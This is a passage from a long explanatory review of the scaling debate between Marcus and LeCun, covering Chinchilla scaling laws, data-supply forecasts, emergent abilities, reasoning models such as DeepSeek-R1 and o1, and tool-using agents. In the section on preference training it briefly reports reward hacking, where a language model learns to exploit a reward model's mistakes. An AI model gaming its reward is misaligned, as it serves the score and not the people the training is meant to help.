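LeCun's proposed agent also needed a configurator, a module that breaks a task into subgoals and sets up the other modules for each one. He called it the "most mysterious" part of the design. He didn't know whether anyone could train the full, many-layered version of JEPA on video, and he expected the work to take many years. His paper proposes a research programme and offers little experimental support of its own. Its criticism of token prediction could be correct even if JEPA fails, and JEPA's success would not show that JEPA is necessary.

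### What language researchers believed

Marcus and LeCun were both famous for their opinions, so their doubts are weak evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They were roughly 5% of the 6,300 or so people who met that condition.

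One statement was that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with any data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would, the largest gap between guess and result in the survey.

The statement is extreme, though. Even someone who expected scale to solve nearly every problem, or to need only one new idea, should have disagreed with it. In the same survey, 57% said that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI and 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, so many respondents seem to have held both views.

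Half of the respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for some important problems. Anyone who believes this should reject the statement about scaling, which 17% accepted, so about a third must have rejected both. They presumably expected progress to need new methods but not linguistic theory, a view closer to LeCun's than to Marcus's.

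The 327 respondents were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about four percentage points, does not apply to the 17% figure. The researchers advertised the survey on Twitter and through their own contacts, and 37% of respondents had heard of it on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. China's share was 3%, compared with 9% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, although companies were building the largest models.

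The surplus of academics may have lowered the 17%, but the surplus of Americans may have raised it. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a model trained only on text could understand language, and people who thought so were also more likely to agree with the statement about scaling. A survey of beliefs can't show whether the researchers were right, and Michael and colleagues said themselves that a majority vote can't settle such questions.

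### Where the sceptics disagreed

Marcus and LeCun agreed that AI needed common sense, reasoning and better models of the world, and that neither scaling nor reinforcement learning alone would provide them. They disagreed about where symbols come from. Marcus suspected that people are born able to manipulate symbols, or born with something that lets them acquire the ability. He cited experiments from his laboratory in which infants picked up abstract patterns and applied them to new examples, and he thought AI would probably need something similar built in. Browning and LeCun thought that symbols are a cultural invention, that people learn to use them through general abilities, and that a neural network could learn to use them too.

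This led to opposite views of the same mistakes. When DALL-E 2 drew a pink beagle instead of a beagle in a pink harness, Marcus took this as evidence that it could not grasp how the parts of a sentence fit together, while Browning and LeCun saw a problem that researchers could overcome. They recalled that in the 1960s critics had declared neural networks stuck, that critics had done so again over the difficulty of training them, the shortage of data and the need for labelled examples, and that researchers had overcome each problem. Marcus replied that past success is a weak guide to future success, and that neural networks' specific failure on inputs unlike their training data had persisted for decades. Minerva, a new model that had just scored 50% on difficult high-school mathematics, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

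Marcus and LeCun disagreed partly about terminology. Marcus said that a system counts as a hybrid even if it learns its symbols, and he included AlphaGo because it searches through a tree of moves. LeCun's paper allows the actor to use the same kind of search when its choices are discrete, such as turning left or right, so LeCun had designed a hybrid by Marcus's definition. But LeCun told ZDNET that adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks was misdirected, and that his design might do the same job without explicit symbols.

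LeCun said in that interview that Marcus had "never contributed anything to AI", and Marcus responded with a list of his peer-reviewed papers. Marcus (2025) recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that LeCun had answered the Nautilus essay by joking that cars with AI driving assistance "aren't hitting walls" either. Yet LeCun's own view was close to the one that he and Browning had attributed to Marcus a few months earlier. He told ZDNET that relying on current methods was like trying to reach the moon with a ladder, and the earlier comparison was the same except that it used a tree.

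### Claims that events can test

| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models become more fluent but no more truthful or better at reasoning | Marcus, citing Google and DeepMind | Steady gains on tests of truthfulness and reasoning as models grow |
| Deep learning alone stays unreliable at exact, rule-based tasks | Marcus | A network with no built-in rules or calculator that multiplies long numbers reliably |
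| Trustworthy AI needs a hybrid system | Marcus | A purely neural system that is reliable enough for high-stakes work |
| Predicting every detail is a poor way to learn from video | LeCun | A video generator that learns physical behaviour as well as a JEPA of similar cost |
| Token predictors can't search for a plan that meets a new goal | LeCun | A token predictor that plans and completes long, unfamiliar tasks |
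| A system trained only on language can't approach human intelligence | Browning and LeCun | A text-only system that matches people across most intellectual tasks |
| Scaled-up existing techniques won't solve every important language problem | 83% of those who took a side in Michael and colleagues' survey | Such techniques solve them all this century |

Most of these are claims that something won't happen, so the best verdict they could get by December 2026 is "open". The claim about hybrids also depends on what counts as a hybrid. Marcus's position is much easier to defend if a neural network that runs a calculator program qualifies than if the rules must be part of the system's own reasoning.

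The survey also contains several forecasts with dates. Of those who took a side, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would be clearly inspired by linguistics or cognitive science research from the past 50 years. Thirty percent expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and job opportunities falling by at least half from their peak. That forecast has a number and a 2032 deadline, and none of Marcus's or LeCun's claims in the table has both.

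## Did performance keep rising with more computing power and data?

Marcus had warned that a scaling law is only an observation and may stop holding. The best-known scaling law of the period appeared in March 2022, the same month as his Nautilus essay. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text.

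### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the same −log p measure as in Gato's training, averaged over the tokens of a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these losses are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

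To test their conclusions, the team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table applies this formula to Chinchilla and to a hypothetical model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

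| | Chinchilla | Ten times larger, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Operations | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |

A hundredfold increase in computing power halves the reducible part of the loss, everything above E, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would bring it down to about 0.06. The first increase lowers the total loss by only 6%. It raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%, and by this formula no model could get past 18.5%. That looks like a small gain for so much computing power, unless the skills people care about depend on the last few percentage points.

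The formula also shows that earlier models such as DeepMind's Gopher had far too little data for their size. Gopher used about as much computing power as Chinchilla and had four times as many parameters (280 billion), but it trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula attributes 0.05 of Gopher's loss to its limited size and 0.25 to its limited training data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. According to an earlier scaling law, developers with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times.

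DeepMind's constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training results from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Refitting the formula gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. DeepMind had rounded its values too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed. With the new constants, the step in the table cuts the reducible loss by 56% instead of half, but the irreducible loss, E, is higher.

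The correction supported DeepMind's main advice, that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the new ones imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla and the team's two other methods of estimation. Other developers also found that size and data should grow roughly together, so this claim held.

The formula is less reliable when it forecasts far beyond the runs it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 paper, reports that the formula describes DeepMind's original runs well when fitted to all of them. When researchers fit it only to the runs that used less computing power and predict the ones that used more, the errors grow as the gap widens.

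### The forecast that text would run out

Under DeepMind's rule, a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for ten times as much text, and the supply of text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (October 2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated when it would run out. They put the largest training sets at about 2 trillion words and their growth at more than 50% a year. They put the supply of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, and its growth at 4–5% a year. High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that had passed some filter, such as votes from readers.

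They predicted that the largest training set would be as large as this whole supply "likely before 2026". Their summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives median dates in 2024. It also calls the assumptions unrealistic because they ruled out major improvements in data efficiency. The team saw only about a 20% chance that a data shortage would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

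The forecast of demand was good. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, more than the 9 trillion that Epoch AI had thought existed. But the estimate of supply was much too low. The June 2024 revision of its *Will we run out of data?* puts the usable supply of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, twenty times what Llama 3 used. The earlier estimate had assumed that about half of high-quality text had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better, which made the estimate five times larger. They had also found that a model could train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

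The 2022 forecast therefore failed. The forecasters had already replaced it eighteen months before the deadline with a new one, which has an 80% range of 2026 to 2032 and has not yet been resolved.

Developers used more text despite the warning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that this ratio does not account for the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users may save money by training a smaller model on more text. GPT-3 and Gopher had one or two tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had nearly 1,900. Epoch calculated that the supply of text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that number.

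Researchers also looked for ways to get more from the text they had. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes repeating scarce text, replacing some of it with synthetic (model-written) text, and mixing it with more plentiful kinds. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) introduces a way to base synthetic text on real documents. At best, this was worth 5.2 times as many tokens as simple repetition. The experiments used models of 400 million and 1.1 billion parameters, so the gain for the largest models may be quite different.

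### Whether skills "emerge" unpredictably

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

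One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's design was to blame, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a larger model, later beat chance with the usual one-directional design, so the change they suggested wasn't needed. Another example weakens Marcus's evidence on truthfulness. The largest Gopher scored more than 20 points above chance on a truthfulness test where smaller versions had done no better than chance. However, the test's makers had chosen questions to be hard for GPT-3, so the questions may have been easier for a different model.

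In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and has the same, independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole number right rises from about 3% to 33% to 77%. The improvement looks steady if researchers count correct digits, but sudden if they count only fully correct numbers.

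Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because accuracy also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly correct answers to overlook. The smoother measure also didn't show at what model size accuracy would start to rise. This second objection matters more for planning, because it doesn't help an accountant much to know that the digits are improving if the whole number has to be right.

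Later work has made task scores easier to predict but has not solved the problem. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores follow from pretraining loss and found that a simple linear law fit closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that better metrics remove only some of the irregularity. It also reports that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ, as long as they trained on the same data. A company that knows its own data may therefore be able to predict its next model's performance much better than outsiders can.

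Other researchers predict test scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that goes straight from computing power to accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of many open models to extend a new model's accuracy curve. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of curve. However, the network is given the earlier part of the curve before it predicts the rest, which is easier than predicting an ability that no model has yet shown.

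The 2022 claim partly held. Test scores do jump, and simple extrapolation from small models still often fails. But some of the jumps came from how the tests were scored, and researchers can now predict many scores fairly well.

### Marcus's three warnings

In October 2022 Marcus described three ways scaling might fail: too little data, too little computing power, and some important tasks that don't improve with scale. He called these "possible failure modes" and gave no deadline, so all three are still open as he worded them, but the evidence he gave for them is easier to judge.

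Marcus cited a proof by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen that language models of the current kind would need an infeasible amount of text to learn meaning, though he admitted that the proof made too many assumptions to be "taken as gospel". He also cited a manuscript's estimate that mastering BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, through scale would take over a quarter of all the electricity the United States used in 2022. Neither shortage had stopped developers by June 2024, when Epoch wrote that the supply of chips was the only major limit they had met. Data has since become a more serious constraint, and Marcus deserves some credit for raising it, though Epoch's forecast was more useful because it included numbers and a date.

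Marcus's third warning rested on a test of implicature, meaning what a speaker implies without saying it. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", most people understand "no". Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, gave models 600 such exchanges and checked whether they chose the correct reading, yes or no. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. The best model in the version of the paper Marcus read scored 80.6%. He wrote that if performance levelled off at 80% on even one important task like this, it "might spell game over for scaling".

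Ruis and colleagues later added newer models to their paper. In October 2026, Kou, Yang and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in *Entertain, then Cancel*.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with pretraining only, shown five examples | 68.7% |
| Best model when Marcus wrote, October 2022 | 80.6% |
| GPT-4, shown one example | 82.3% |
| GPT-4, shown five examples with written reasoning | 86.5% |
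| Qwen3-8B, no examples and no reasoning | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples, up to 512 tokens of reasoning | 84.0% |
| Average person | 86.2% |

Models could therefore score above 80%, and GPT-4 matched the average person in 2023. The best person still scored higher, at about 90%. Kou and colleagues also cite an earlier result of 87% for a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, whose prompt told it to reason from the rules of ordinary conversation. That model already existed in 2022, so part of the apparent limit came from how researchers had asked the questions.

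It is less clear that scale caused the improvement. Ruis and colleagues found that models with only pretraining did not improve significantly with size when given no examples. The best models had received further training on a wide variety of tasks, each with its own written instruction. After that training, scores did rise with size, from 56.5% for the smallest model in one OpenAI series to 72.3% for the largest. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) also found that larger models came closer to human readings of indirect remarks. Marcus was wrong about the ceiling, but he had some reason to doubt that pretraining larger models would remove it.

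The result for Qwen3-8B shows how much a model with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters can now do. But its developers trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, so some of its ability comes from their scale. The test has also been public for years, and some of the questions may have been in the model's training data.

Models still struggle with other kinds of implicature. When a speaker says "some students passed", listeners usually infer that not all of them did. Kou and colleagues found that reasoning for longer made 30 of 40 open models less likely to draw this inference from "some", or the similar one from "or", and GPT-5 showed the same effect. The models often started with the ordinary reading and then moved to the strictly logical one. A model can therefore score well on Ruis's test and still misunderstand what people mean, although this is not a simple failure of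 scale.

### Slower returns, and computing power up to 2026

Around the start of 2025, some prominent people in AI said that pretraining was running short of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk claimed that AI training had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this and points out that almost all models had learned from the public web. Epoch's estimates are also evidence against Musk's claim. Llama 3 had used about a twentieth of the usable public text, and private messages and closed platforms held perhaps 2 quadrillion more tokens. Epoch doubted that developers could use much of this private text, for legal and privacy reasons, and thought that using it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

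Sutskever's remark is easier to defend. Computing power was growing much faster than the supply of human text, so data eventually had to become the tighter limit. The 2026 paper on synthetic text describes this change as happening in the largest models.

The scaling law's formula predicted slower returns from the start, so they do not show that the law broke. The practical question is how long developers can keep paying for more computing power, and from 2022 to 2024 they paid for very large increases. PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues quote estimates of about 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, twenty times as much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch analysis that found the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year.

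At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. If the growth continued from PaLM's release to April 2026, the largest training run by then used roughly 250 to 600 times as much computing power as PaLM. That range is an extrapolation, and even the figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, since OpenAI did not publish the size of its training set.

Data would set a more definite limit. If developers had to stop at 300 trillion tokens, the term B/D^β would stop shrinking, and they could reduce the loss only by making models larger. Epoch AI calculated that larger models alone could match the gains from up to about a hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling before progress levelled off. Epoch expected developers to get round the limit with synthetic data, images and video, or methods that learn more from each token. There may be a wall of roughly the kind Marcus described, but on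 Epoch's estimates the field had not reached it in 2022 and was unlikely to reach it before the late 2020s.

Results from 2026 cannot show how much of the recent progress came from pretraining, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and can use more computing power each time a model answers. For example, a few hundred tokens of reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's implicature score. With no limit on the length of its reasoning, the model scored 82.0%.

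## Did progress need new methods as well as scale?

By 2026, developers of the leading AI products had supplemented large pretrained models with training on human preferences, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, extra computation while the model answers, and tools such as code interpreters, which run programs the model writes. Marcus sees these additions as proof that scale was not enough, while many enthusiasts see them as other forms of scaling. Researchers had published early forms of nearly all these additions by the end of 2022.

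### What developers added

A pretrained model continues text, and a likely continuation of one question is another question. Preference training makes the model more likely to give a useful answer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The usual formula is:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

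If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This can also teach the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that one training stage used preference rewards in only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. DeepSeek also used an earlier model instead of people to judge which answers were more helpful.

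Mathematics and programming allow a simpler reward, because a program can check the answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning of this general kind for o1, which it released in September 2024 with few details. DeepSeek published its own method four months later. For its experimental model R1-Zero, it took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, each with its reasoning first.
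2. A program rewards each answer for a correct result and for following the required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the model can change at once.

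Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The correct answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning during this training, which ran for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and the preference rewards.

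A model can use more computation at answer time by reasoning for longer or by making many separate attempts. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. DeepSeek found that a vote over 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning training, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

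To use a tool, a model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a short Python program. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code repeats this cycle many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests.

Little of this would have surprised a specialist in 2022. OpenAI had described preference training for GPT-3 that spring, as InstructGPT. PaLM's prompts contained step-by-step solutions, an earlier GPT-3 system had a calculator and an answer checker, and Minerva chose its answers by a vote over many attempts. In March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had published STaR, a method that trained a model further on its own written solutions when they reached the right answer. Researchers did not know how far reinforcement learning with such a simple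 reward could take a large model.

### How much the additions depended on scale

DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the pretrained model.

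Another experiment in the same paper suggests that size is less decisive when a small model's pretraining suits the task. Reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek also trained small models to imitate R1's solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% after imitation, but 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. A company can therefore sell a small model that reasons well, but training it by imitation requires a large model first.

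Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much more pretraining would have matched the gain from reasoning models. It fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was around ten times, with results ranging from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally in the one family of models where Epoch could separate them. The figures are rough because Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

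Marcus argued in early 2025 that reasoning models had improved in certain domains, such as coding and mathematics, but not across the board, as GPT-4 had. Epoch's data partly support him. Gains were largest on tasks where a program can check the answers, and a creative writing test showed almost none. But only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed no improvement, and scores on most rose by more than five percentage points. Benchmarks favour questions with checkable answers, so the share of everyday work that benefited may be smaller than the share of benchmarks that did.

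Overall progress also sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but its estimated start is five months before o1's release, so something else may have contributed.

OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly as it used more computing power, both for reinforcement learning and for each answer. *o1: A Technical Primer* calls this "a new frontier of the bitter lesson", after Sutton's essay. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same model, that "we needed new techniques". Both descriptions are accurate, because the method was new and its results improved with more computing power.

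### Dividing the credit between computing power and better methods

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much computing power it saves. A method that matches an older one with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold gain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods produced a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Computing power grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Measured in powers of ten, better methods contributed about 4.3 of the combined 11.3, or nearly two-fifths of the progress.

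This assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues checked this and found that model size had a negligible effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the savings do depend on size.

Researchers rebuilt older methods and removed newer improvements one at a time. In small models, all the improvements they tested together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they lowered the target error. Extrapolating this trend to the computing power of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage.

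| Change in method | Estimated gain at 2023 levels of computing power |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| From the older scaling rule to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when counted in powers of ten. With a millionth of that computing power, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. If this is right, the distinction between scale and new methods is partly artificial, because the transformer was a new method whose value came mostly from making it large.

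The estimate requires a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTMs. Their explanation of the earlier result is still plausible. Developers used more computing power each year, so historical data can't distinguish gains that come with size from gains that come with time.

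Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the model used for comparison. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

Data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo 2 with improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for most of the gain, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so both studies could be right.

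Published estimates of the annual gain in efficiency vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold gain per year, alongside fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of the largest models. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes a range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute used to reach a given level of ability. It may be a poor measure of progress at the leading developers, because developers that are catching up can learn from the leaders' methods and sometimes from their models' answers. Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the usual assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

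None of these figures shows how much the additions since 2022 mattered. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reasoning and reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't really be expressed as efficiency. For example, there is no sensible answer to how much larger GPT-3 would have to be to behave like a helpful assistant.

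### Is a language model with tools neurosymbolic?

Marcus has counted the additions as support for his side of the argument, and his claims have become larger over time. In early 2025 he called R1 a win for neurosymbolic AI because its training used a rule-based reward. That July, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he also counted models that call a Python interpreter. In April 2026 he gave Claude Code the title of his essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, and wrote that it "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." A month later Marcus (2026) declared the substance of his March 2022 essay "100% correct".

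The argument from R1 is weak. The rules check answers during training, and the finished model reasons without them. Atari games also calculate their scores by rules, but hardly anyone would call a network a hybrid because it learned from those scores.

Marcus's argument about code interpreters is much better. Running a Python program is symbol manipulation by any normal definition, and his 2022 definition of a hybrid was similarly broad. In a 2018 paper he had described deep learning as one tool among many. Tools also improve results. When xAI launched Grok 4, the model scored much higher with tools than without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. Other researchers found that models that failed at long versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, did much better when they could write code.

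Marcus's evidence about Claude Code came from leaked source code. He found a file at the centre of the harness with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, much of it if-then rules of the kind early AI researchers wrote. The file shows that Anthropic uses conventional programming where it needs predictable behaviour, but not how much of the agent's ability comes from those rules. All neural networks, including Gato, run inside ordinary software.

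People in the field don't agree on what "neurosymbolic AI" means either. Scientific American calls the definition "blurry". A survey by Mättas, Järv and Tammet (2026) uses the term only for systems in which symbolic structures take part directly in learning or inference, and treats the use of external tools without such a link as a neighbouring subject. Claude Code might not count as neurosymbolic under that definition.

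Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, offers another reading in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026). He draws on a 1986 book by the connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks. They thought that people are good at spotting patterns but not naturally good at logic, so people write symbols down to turn a hard inference into a series of easy steps. With practice, they learn to do some of the steps in their heads. On this view, a network that writes and runs a program is using symbols as a tool, as a mathematician does with pencil and paper, and the network itself determines what to write.

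Lampinen takes his main evidence from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 DeepMind's system searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. It reached silver-medal level after people translated the problems into Lean. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The models had also improved, so the change of method doesn't explain all of the gain, but dropping the formal language clearly did no harm. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned all 42 points on that year's problems without tools.

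These results count against Marcus's 2018 claim that deep learning excels at perceptual classification and symbolic systems at inference and abstraction. Olympiad proofs consist almost entirely of inference and abstraction. The results fit better with the 2022 view of Browning, LeCun and de Freitas that networks could learn to use symbols by themselves.

*Whither Symbols?* (2025) goes further and argues that such advances undermine the historical arguments for symbols in the human mind. That is a claim about psychology, so Marcus could be wrong about it and still be right about engineering. If companies can build dependable products only by adding interpreters and checkers to a network, his practical advice was good however the human mind works. Lampinen himself expects that the systems behind recent mathematical discoveries wrote programs as they worked and may have used symbolic software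 to verify results.

In 2022, Marcus advised adding tools, but he also said that trustworthy AI would need more than deep learning, and he doubted that reinforcement learning could supply what scaling could not. o1 and R1 are deep learning models trained with reinforcement learning. They support his view that larger pretrained models would not be enough, but count against his view of what was missing.

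### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both sides expect good products to combine neural networks with symbolic tools, so the success of such products isn't evidence for either side over the other. Changing the network and the harness (the software around it) separately would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old network in an old harness completes 30% of a set of programming tasks. If a new network in the old harness completes 60%, and the old network in a new harness completes 35%, the network accounts for most of the improvement. If the new harness helped much more than the new network, that would support what Marcus said about Claude Code.

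Researchers could also track the gap between models with and without tools on exact tasks, such as multiplying very long numbers. If the gap disappears as networks improve, tools are a convenience, as calculators are for people who can do arithmetic. If it persists through several more generations, that would suggest networks need exact symbols from outside. Researchers could also check whether developers can delete hand-written rules from their harnesses when a better model arrives, as Sutton's history suggests they will.

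Before any of these tests, Marcus would have to decide whether a network that taught itself flawless multiplication counts as neurosymbolic. His 2022 definition allowed a hybrid to learn its symbols, so such a network might count, and then no result could go against him.

### What Sutskever and LeCun said later

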